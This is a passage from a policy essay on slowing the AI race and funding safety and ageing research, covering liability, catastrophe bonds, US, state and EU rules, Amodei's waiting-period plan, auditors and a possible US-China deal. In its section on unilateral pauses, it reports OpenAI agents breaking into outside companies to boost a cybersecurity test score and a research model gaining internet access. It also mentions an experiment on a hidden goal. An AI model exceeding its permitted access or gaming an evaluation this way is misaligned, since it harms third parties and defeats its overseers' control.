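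Shared liability is also meant to make labs watch one another, because each would have a financial reason to share safety research and to press a reckless rival to change. The law could make the lab that caused the harm spend everything it had before the others paid, so that it couldn't just pass on the bill. Friedman considers this probably the cleanest safeguard, but thinks it might sometimes be better to keep the lab in business, for example if it were close to a safety breakthrough. In that case, the others might pay whatever exceeded a fixed sum. A lab that has to spend everything first is bankrupt with or without shared liability, so sharing gives it little new reason to make its own models safer. Capping its share at a fixed sum could weaken the reason it already has, unless it had to repay the others later, as Friedman suggests it might. Friedman would charge riskier labs more, but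 suggests estimating risk from computing power, model size and revenue, which measure a lab's size rather than how careful it is.

The nuclear industry's experience with shared liability is discouraging. From 1975, American operators had to share the cost of one another's accidents, much as Friedman proposes for AI labs. Trout points out that they did not set up their safety institute or mutual insurer until after the Three Mile Island accident. The possibility of a future bill did not prompt them to act, though an upfront premium might have. Shared liability among AI labs would also need an exemption from competition law, and collecting from a lab in another country would be difficult.

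### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could provide some of the money instead. A hurricane insurer can sell a catastrophe bond, which pays investors high interest but lets the insurer keep their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, with labs paying more interest if they score badly on an independent safety index.

The proposal assumes that investors would face a 2% chance each year of losing their money, and would demand 10 to 14% a year because the risk is so hard to judge. If five labs each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover, at most 0.01% of the $5 trillion disaster. According to AI Frontiers, the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, which is still at most 0.1% of that amount. If a poor safety score doubled a lab's payment, the extra $10 million would be trivial to a company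 with billions in revenue.

The bonds' price might be more useful than the money they provide, since it would give a public estimate of a danger that labs and their critics now argue about. But Trout and colleagues caution that labs know far more than investors do, so someone would still have to audit the labs before the price meant much. The price also wouldn't reflect the chance of extinction, because investors who feared extinction would have no extra reason to refuse the bonds if they wouldn't be alive to bear the loss.

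## Can laws and agreements slow the AI race?

Lawsuits and insurance make harm costly for AI labs, but a lab that expects a large enough reward for being first may accept the cost and keep racing. Governments can also set rules that apply before anyone gets hurt. Most of their rules so far don't reduce the reward for being first, so they may make labs more careful without slowing them down.

### What each tool changes

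| Tool | What it changes for a lab | Effect on the reward for being first |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety plans and incidents | Carelessness can damage its reputation and give evidence to courts | None |
| Audits | It must show outsiders that its precautions work | None |
| Testing before release | It has to wait, and may have to fix or withdraw the model | Small, unless the tester can block a release |
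| Limits on speed or computing power | It can no longer turn money into a lead as quickly | Direct |
| Penalties | Breaking a rule costs money | Depends on the rule |

Limits on speed or computing power are the most direct way to slow the race. In Gan's model, they reduce the danger far more when they bind every lab than when one lab restrains itself.

Penalties matter only if they are large compared with what a lab gains by breaking the rule. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its AI safety law, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The European Union can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at the same rate.

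### What the US government has done

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026. He had refused to sign an earlier draft in May because he feared it would endanger America's lead over China, Newsday (2026) reported. Under that draft, developers would have been asked to submit their models 90 days before release, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, helped shorten the period to 30 days, keep the scheme voluntary and rule out licensing, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*.

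The final order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires security agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that the order gives officials no clear task during those 30 days beyond deciding whether the model is covered.

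In August the leading labs agreed to a more detailed framework, which the administration did not plan to publish. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If so, it does not cover the Chinese models that worry Washington most. A month's wait would hardly affect who wins the race if every lab accepted it, but under a voluntary scheme a lab that skips the wait gains a month on its rivals.

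The government has gone further than its own order. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in all but name.

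The action against Anthropic shows that the US government can stop a release within days, without a new law. But this is a poor way to change incentives, because a lab can't prepare for a standard it hasn't seen, and an order against one company gives its competitors an advantage. A policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute warned Newsday that the government could use its discretion against companies it was already fighting, such as Anthropic, which was then in a legal dispute with the Pentagon.

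On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, a second internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports.

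The board committee could be useful, because directors might learn of a danger from regular reports before a release. But the accord has no penalties and no limit on the pace of AI development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

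The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a September poll in which 55% of Americans said that slowing AI development would be good.

### State and European laws

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, describe their safety tests when they release a new model, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets similar duties but requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supported both laws, and another in Illinois, as transparency measures. He argued that the dangers of AI now required binding rules like those that aviation regulators apply to aircraft.

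Federal law could replace these state laws before they have much effect. The White House (2026) has proposed that Congress override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. A bipartisan draft bill from June would have temporarily suspended some state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

The EU's AI Act has the strongest penalties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026, and can order a model off the European market. Tanner and colleagues report that the EU has postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI by 16 months. Those rules cover uses such as hiring and credit, so the delay does little to relax the duties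 on frontier labs. However, these duties don't limit how fast a lab can train its next model.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and their leaders have promised to act on AI. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes one professor of public affairs who expects Trump to veto whatever they pass and another who thinks some Republicans may now cooperate.

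### Proposals for a slower pace

On 28 July 2026 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, including Dario Amodei's. The signatories wrote that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing everyone down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi stressed that they were asking for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

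Amodei's September call for a slower pace went further, and the four biggest labs endorsed it within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). At the end of November Amodei published an outline for a law. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and has five parts:

- Labs would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
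- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model, and the government could block its release, its internal use or further training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the labs with roughly the access of an employee.
- Labs would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- Labs could not train or release models beyond set levels of capability unless their safety and security had kept up.

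The first three are disclosure, testing and audits. The tests have much more force than any current US rule because they come with the power to block training. The last two would affect the race directly. The fifth resembles the promise to pause that Anthropic abandoned in February, except that it would bind every lab.

The waiting period, the newest idea, is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors without people. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has started with 14 days of its own. How much the wait would slow a lab depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose the next model needs six months of research at the current speed, and the newly trained one would make research two or ten times as fast.

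| Speed-up from the new model | Months to build the next one, no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 10 times | 0.6 | 1.0 | 3.3 |

During the wait, researchers keep using the older model. If AI doubles the speed of research, a 90-day wait adds about six weeks. If AI makes research ten times as fast, the wait adds nearly three months and the work takes more than five times as long. So the rule is mild now but would slow labs most during a rapid takeoff, when most of the danger arises in Gan's scenario. It would also reduce the reward for being first, because a lab with a stronger model couldn't immediately use it to pull further ahead.

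Such a rule would be hard to enforce. Anthropic still lets its staff use a new model for safety and security work during the 14 days, and some of that work could also help make the next model more capable.

### How far will one lab go alone?

OpenAI has stopped its own work more than once this year. In an escape it disclosed in July, its AI agents hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training.

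In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI signed the White House accord during this pause. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has built a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

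The September pause is evidence that a leading lab will stop without waiting for its rivals. But OpenAI gave up little by stopping. Gan's estimate for a month's delay implies that eleven days would reduce a lab's chance of winning the prize by about 0.6 percentage points. OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop, since another escape could have led to lawsuits or a government ban. And it knew it could start again once it had repaired a specific fault, whereas a lab that stopped because nobody understood its models well enough would not know when it could restart.

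Anthropic has recently put off training its next model from November until at least January, and Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. The company has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

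In Gan's model, a six-week delay would still only slightly reduce the chance of winning for one of three evenly matched labs, from 33% to about 31%. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, so investors did not immediately punish the delay. One morning's prices are weak evidence, though, and some buyers may have hoped for a law that would protect the company's position.

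### Would limits protect the leaders?

The first objection to Amodei's plan is about who proposed it. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Karpf (2026) comes from the opposite political direction and wants stronger regulation, but he argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei is the wrong person to set the pace because his company, Anthropic, is currently winning the race.

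The suspicion is reasonable, because companies that already have lawyers, auditors and friends in government can bear the cost of rules more easily than newcomers can. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump in 2025. Smaller labs told Nolan that a secret framework agreed with a few large companies might steer customers towards government-approved models.

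A company can have selfish reasons for supporting a good rule, and the parts of Amodei's plan would affect the leading lab differently. Expensive audits favour large companies, although the plan exempts companies far from the frontier. A freeze on capability would preserve the leading lab's position, while the waiting period would weaken it, because the lab with the strongest model gives up the most when it can't use that model for research. Congress could also reduce the risk of regulatory capture by letting people with no stake in a lab set the thresholds, and by publishing them.

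### Would China overtake?

Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait added six weeks to each new model, and Chinese labs kept their present pace, the lead would be gone after four to eight models, or after two to five with the tenfold speed-up. This seems to me a stronger objection than capture, because a limit that binds only American labs is not really a common rule.

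Amodei replies that the United States can slow down at home while holding China back. He wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking machines, no remote access to data centres for Chinese companies, and better protection against theft. He would also crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Chinese labs that rely on distillation would slow down somewhat if the leading American labs did, though it is unclear by how much. A lab that already has enough chips and good ideas of its own might not slow at all.

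The United States could also delay somewhat without falling behind if its lead is as long as Amodei thinks. Using part of that lead for safety is justified because finishing first helps no one if the winner loses control of its AI. But this argument doesn't justify an open-ended limit that China hasn't also adopted.

### What delay costs

Slowing AI development also delays new medicines, cheaper goods and scientific discoveries. If these benefits would last indefinitely and society discounts them at 3% a year, a three-month delay reduces their present value by about 0.7%. The delay is worth it if it cuts the chance of a disaster that would destroy all of the benefits by at least about 0.7 percentage points. That is a modest requirement for someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10%, but someone who puts it at 0.5% could not justify the delay even if it removed the risk entirely.

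In this calculation, a benefit that arrives three months late is worth almost as much as one that arrives on time, but people who die during those months would miss it entirely. However, a waiting period on research use doesn't take away anything customers already have, since they keep the current models while the next one is delayed.

### Who would check?

A limit is useful only if someone can check whether labs follow it, and governments have few people who can. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for compulsory tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. Under the proposal, the Center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the Center missed its deadline. The tests would therefore restrain labs only to the extent that the Center had enough staff and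 equipment to keep up with them.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposes "regulatory markets" to get around this shortage. The government would set required outcomes, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better ways to check AI. Hadfield's supporters argue that private specialists understand AI better than officials and can update their methods faster than a legislature can amend a law.

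*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) describes three legislative efforts to have verifiers check AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully shield it. A California bill that offered a full shield failed.

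Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could take their securities to whichever credit-rating agency was most generous, so agencies that needed the business had reason to give high ratings. AI verifiers would have a similar incentive to be lenient. The government could withdraw lenient verifiers' licences, but recognising leniency takes the expertise that the government lacked in the first place.

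Defenders of private verifiers point to Underwriters Laboratories, which people trust even though manufacturers pay it to test their electrical goods. Weil answers that toaster buyers want a safe product because a faulty one could burn down their own homes, whereas much of the danger from AI falls on people who never bought it. He would give the job to insurers, who lose money if they misjudge a risk.

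A simpler remedy, with some evidence behind it, is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues, reports an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally hired their own environmental auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more honestly, and the plants then polluted less.

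A regulator could assign verifiers to AI labs in the same way and charge the labs a fee. The rechecks would be harder, because nobody can measure the danger of an AI model the way they measure smoke from a chimney. There may also be little need for a market in verifiers, since there are only about five frontier labs. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing.

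### Protecting staff who report danger

Employees are often the first to know when a lab has skipped a test or broken a limit. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but many dangerous choices in AI development are legal. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused, believing he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan's model uses.

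SB 53 forbids developers in California from punishing certain employees for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no law. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices the same danger would have to rely on more general laws. Under SB 53, the largest developers must also provide an anonymous channel for internal reports. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover a wider group, including contractors. In the EU, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had legal protection since August 2026.

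Laws that protect whistleblowers are cheap and would make almost every other rule easier to enforce. A lab is less likely to cheat on a waiting period if any of several hundred researchers could safely report it. But these laws protect employees' jobs, not the value of their shares, which might fall sharply after a report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud 10 to 30% of large penalties. The same share of a $1 million fine would be at most $300,000, far less than many lab employees could lose on their shares.

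### What a deal with China would need

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* points out that companies and countries could slow down together only if each could verify that the others were complying. Whistleblowers would be much less help in checking an international agreement, since a Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a secret project could go to prison.

Computing power is the obvious thing to count, because training a frontier model takes many advanced chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. Tanner and colleagues cite a UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. An agreement between the two countries could therefore cover about 90% of that computing power.

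A lab can use the same chips to serve customers, study safety or improve capability, so counting chips doesn't show how they are used. To enforce a limit on capability research, inspectors would have to see what ran on the chips without being able to steal the model or its design. A cap on the total number of chips would be easier to check, but it would also restrict harmless uses.

The two governments would also have to agree on what was fair. Equal percentage cuts would preserve an American advantage of five to one, which China has little reason to accept. China might want access to better chips in return for a limit, but Amodei's plan depends on denying it those chips. Export controls may give Washington something to bargain with, but only if it is willing to trade them away.

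Formal talks have produced little so far. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. During Xi's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomed these steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline could keep either country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it wouldn't limit what either one builds.

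The United States and China are building separate institutions. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in July to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The American-led Pax Silica group, which focuses on chip and mineral supplies, has 24 signatories. All 193 members of the United Nations also met in Geneva in July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the US delegate emphasised adoption and economic growth. They will meet again in May 2027.

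Rivals have agreed to limits before when each could check that the others were complying. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions from a distance. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. A similar agreement for AI might limit the largest new data centres, which satellites can see, and leave the harder question of what runs inside them for later.

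## Can governments and donors fund what markets leave out?

Slowing AI development reduces the danger only if researchers use the extra time to learn how to control AI. Much of what they learn would help every lab, so each lab has little reason to pay for it. Basic research on ageing has the same problem. Both kinds of research produce public goods, which governments and charities can fund without expecting a profit.

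### Who pays for knowledge that anyone can use?

The US National Institute on Aging pays three laboratories to give the same compounds to mice and record how long the mice live. In 2009 the laboratories reported that rapamycin lengthened the animals' lives even when treatment began at 20 months, which is old for a mouse. Many other compounds have had little or no effect on lifespan. Publishing those failures mainly saves other people from repeating the work, so a company would gain little by paying for the tests.

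*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) makes a similar point about AI safety methods, but also gives an example of a company that gained by sharing. Volvo made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959, let other carmakers copy it and became famous for safety. But Volvo's belts were visible and mainly protected the people who bought the cars, unlike most safeguards against an AI disaster. Publishing safety research may improve a lab's reputation and help it attract staff, but these benefits probably aren't enough to make labs fund all the research society would want.

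### How much money is there?

Neither field has an agreed funding total, because people disagree about what belongs in each field. Most of these figures are at least a year old.

| Source of money | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US National Institute on Aging, Division of Aging Biology | About $350 million a year in the early 2020s | Basic research on why bodies age |
| Hevolution, a Saudi-backed foundation | About $400 million in total by early 2025 | Grants and investments in companies |
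| Private investors in longevity | About $8.5 billion in 2024 | Much more than drugs against ageing |
| Donors to AI safety | Somewhat over $100 million in 2024 | Mostly research and policy work outside the labs |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year | Testing and research |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | About $10 million a year | Testing and standards |
| AI labs' own safety work | Unknown | No agreed definition |

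The first figure is probably the most reliable, because it is one division's budget. It is less than 1% of the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. If ageing research is defined more broadly, the NIH spends several billion dollars a year on it, but most of that goes to diseases of older people, especially Alzheimer's. The private total comes from Longevity.Technology, a trade publication that defines the industry broadly. ARPA-H's PROSPR programme would add about $29 million a year.

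The total for donations to AI safety is an estimate that people in the field pieced together from published grants, and it could be well off. About half came from one funder, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. The labs themselves probably spend more, but nobody outside can measure how much, since much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it a better product. Their promises are a poor guide to what they spend. OpenAI once pledged to give its safety team 20% of the computing power the company had secured, but Arbel reports that the team got only 1 to 2%.

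Stanford University's AI Index put companies' worldwide investment in AI at about $252 billion in 2024, including mergers and share purchases. Donors spent about 0.05% as much on safety. Data centres cost far more than researchers, so the low percentage doesn't prove that safety lacks money.

A better test is what the research might be worth. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from what people pay to avoid other risks of death. At $10 million per life, cutting everyone's risk by one in 10,000 is worth $1,000 a person, or about $340 billion for the United States. Jones finds that many assumptions justify spending at least 1% of national income a year, even if only people now alive count. This depends on whether more money would reduce the risk by that much, and nobody has good evidence that it would or wouldn't.

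The same reasoning favours research on ageing. Fifty years of the ageing division's budget comes to about $17.5 billion. If that spending added one percentage point to the chance of the advance that Goldman and colleagues valued at $7.1 trillion, the expected gain would be $71 billion.

### The OpenAI Foundation as a donor

One new donor could change the totals in both fields. The OpenAI Foundation held shares and rights to shares in OpenAI worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing. It had given away very little by then. The nonprofit, then named OpenAI, listed about $7.6 million in grants in its 2024 filing, and it gave about $41 million in 2025.

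The Foundation has since promised far more. Zaremba announced the programme on AI's risks in *Resilience in the age of AI*, and Heath lists two of the others in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (2026). *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes the grants for medical data, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) covers the latest round of grants for local groups.

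| Announced | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Curing diseases and AI resilience | $25 billion, with no deadline |
| March 2026 | All programmes over the next year, including the first part of the $25 billion | At least $1 billion |
| April 2026 | Alzheimer's disease | $100 million |
| May 2026 | Jobs and the economy | $250 million |
| June 2026 | AI resilience | More than $130 million, not yet final |
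| September 2026 | Open data for medical research | More than $125 million |
| October 2026 | 163 community nonprofits | $50 million |

In December a spokesperson for the OpenAI Foundation said it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to Eastmoney's *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列* (2026), a Chinese news report. The Foundation seems to be keeping the promise it made in March, but $1 billion is only 0.6% of its assets at the end of 2025. US law makes private foundations pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion. The rule doesn't apply to the Foundation because it still qualifies as a public charity, as Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*. Spending $8 billion well would also be difficult for an organisation that is still hiring its first head of grant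 operations.

None of these programmes targets ageing itself, but the data programme might help. Mahajan and Trefethen argue that some valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough incentive to pay for them. One of their grants will test whether a nonprofit can acquire and publish the regulatory files of failed drugs, which include animal safety tests and letters from the FDA. If the makers of failed drugs against ageing took part, later companies could avoid repeating their mistakes.

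"AI resilience" also covers more than AI safety in the strict sense. Its four areas are engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people, so only part of the $130 million belongs in the donors' total for AI safety. OpenAI the company has separately committed $1 billion to cyberdefence, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). This commitment consists of AI tools, training and technical help for essential services. These may be useful, but they aren't safety research and could win OpenAI customers.

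The OpenAI Foundation's wealth creates a conflict of interest. If a research group it funded showed that OpenAI's models were dangerous, and the company's value fell by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.7 billion, more than all the grants it has approved since spring. Nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring, though the Foundation says it operates independently of the company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) describes similar worries among charities.

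The conflict could affect which projects get money even if nobody interferes with a grant. Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the resilience programme, told Heath that "there is no way to align fire" and that people need to be resilient to the outcomes. A donor that gets richer as AI spreads might prefer helping society cope with AI to helping it slow AI down. But in his essay, Zaremba calls for independent institutions to test models, and those could become a real check on OpenAI.

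Selling shares would reduce the Foundation's conflict of interest. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the Foundation would keep control of the company's board even if it sold its whole stake. It could then own a broad mix of investments and still overrule management. A simpler step would be to let an outside panel choose the grants for testing AI models, so that no one with a duty to OpenAI's shareholders chose who tests its models.

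### Do patient grants lead to bolder research?

Funders also influence how far ahead researchers plan. A standard NIH project grant lasts three to five years, and scientists need results to get it renewed. Since a laboratory mouse lives two to three years, a single lifespan study can take up most of a grant. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large US charity, instead supports chosen scientists for seven-year terms and lets them change direction. In the 1990s its terms lasted five years, but the charity usually renewed them at least once and gave scientists it dropped a further period of reduced funding.

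In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso tested whether this makes a difference. MIT News reported that they wanted people to discuss how funders manage research money, not only how much they spend. The study tracked the work of 73 life scientists who won Howard Hughes support between 1993 and 1995 until 2006, according to Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2009), a science blog. The main comparison group was 393 scientists with NIH grants who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. A second group of 92 held a special NIH award for highly promising projects.

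Howard Hughes picks people who are already doing well, so a simple comparison would overstate the effect of its support. The economists gave more weight to prize-winners whose earlier records resembled those of the Howard Hughes scientists, then compared how each group's work changed. Howard Hughes support raised the number of papers by an estimated 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% in the field by an estimated 96%. Its scientists also took up new topics more often, judging by the keywords on their papers.

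They also had more flops, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than even their least-cited earlier work. This is the most persuasive result, because a charity that had merely picked better scientists should have seen fewer flops. The increase in both hits and flops suggests that the scientists took bigger risks.

The selection committee may still have seen promise that a publication record doesn't show. Howard Hughes also offered more money and prestige than an ordinary grant, so the study can't isolate how much of the effect came from patience. And results from 73 elite scientists may not predict how an average laboratory would respond.

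A laboratory experiment by Florian Ederer and Manso, *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013), avoids the selection problem by assigning people to pay schemes at random. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand and could either adjust a familiar strategy or look for a better location. About 80% of those whose pay depended only on profits in the second half ended up at the best location, compared with about 60% of those on a fixed wage and about 40% of those who earned a share of profits throughout. A short game is very different from a scientific career, but the result supports the idea that people explore more when early failure doesn't reduce their pay.

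Long grants seem to suit ageing research especially well, since animals and patients take years to age. In AI safety, a ten-year plan could be obsolete within a year. Tolerating failure is still valuable there, but funders might do better to support people for several years and let them choose new projects every few months.

### Rewards for safer AI

Governments can also pay labs to do more safety work themselves. Arbel argues that such rewards suit the current political climate in the United States, because they don't require Congress to restrict American companies.

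Prizes work best when everyone can recognise a winning entry. In 2025 DARPA, the US defence research agency, gave $4 million to the winner of a contest to build AI that finds and repairs software flaws. The organisers had planted flaws, so they could count how many each entry found. A similar contest could test methods for finding hidden goals in AI models. In a 2025 experiment Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and three of four teams found it. But a goal that researchers plant may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

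A tax credit would pay part of the cost of a lab's safety research, much as the Orphan Drug Act did for trials of drugs for rare diseases. Arbel notes that drug companies already had plenty of money and that the credit changed how they spent it. A credit wouldn't help a lab that owes no tax unless the government paid it in cash or let the lab use it later.

Arbel also suggests a credit for customers, perhaps 10% of what they pay for AI that has passed a safety certification. This would give foreign developers a reason to meet American standards. But if all of Anthropic's sales qualified, the credit would cost about $6.8 billion a year at the company's third-quarter sales rate. The credit would also make frontier AI cheaper, and higher sales would give labs more money to race with.

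Public purchasing is easier to target. A government could favour suppliers that let outsiders test their models. The United States used its buying power to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, for instance. Arbel would also offer such AI suppliers faster security clearances, simpler paperwork and access to government data. But officials who buy AI may care more about other things. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over the company's limits on military uses of its models.

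A safe harbour protects people from lawsuits or penalties if they follow stated rules. Connecticut's certificates, which help an AI company in court, are a mild version. This protection rewards a lab for meeting the standard but gives it less reason to exceed it, so a standard that is too low could make things worse. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, proposes a different kind, in which AI companies agree not to sue or ban outside researchers who test models in good faith. This would cost almost nothing and produce knowledge that every user could share.

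Arbel proposes a presidential medal for safety research to motivate labs that care about status. Winners would have to publish some of their methods. Arbel cites a US recognition scheme whose member workplaces have injury rates about half their industries' average, but this is weak evidence because only workplaces with good safety records can join.

### Would companies have paid anyway?

Suppose a lab already spends $500 million a year on safety. A 20% tax credit would give it $100 million even if it changed nothing. If the credit led it to spend $20 million more on safety, the public would have paid about $5 for each extra dollar of research. A credit that covered only spending above last year's level would avoid most of this waste, but labs could still relabel ordinary work as safety, as some drug companies relabelled common diseases as rare ones.

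Evidence from other fields is fairly encouraging. In *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* (2023), Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues compared British companies just below and just above the size limit for generous tax relief. The relief roughly doubled research spending. But unlike frontier labs, these companies were modest-sized and may have struggled to raise money.

Grants to outside researchers also seem to add to company research instead of replacing it. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2019), by Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat, used quirks in how the NIH ranks grant applications, which give some research areas more money for reasons unrelated to their promise. An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to about 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies. This supports public funding for research on the biology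 of ageing. AI labs might respond differently, since a lab that can get safety methods for free may cut its own safety team and move the staff to capability research.

### Does safety research speed up AI?

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, showed how to train an AI system on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. They hoped this would help AI do what people want. OpenAI later used the method to build ChatGPT, whose success intensified the race. Christiano argued in 2023 that the method had sped up AI only modestly, partly because companies would have found other ways to make their models useful. That seems plausible, but he helped invent the method, and nobody can test what would have happened without it.

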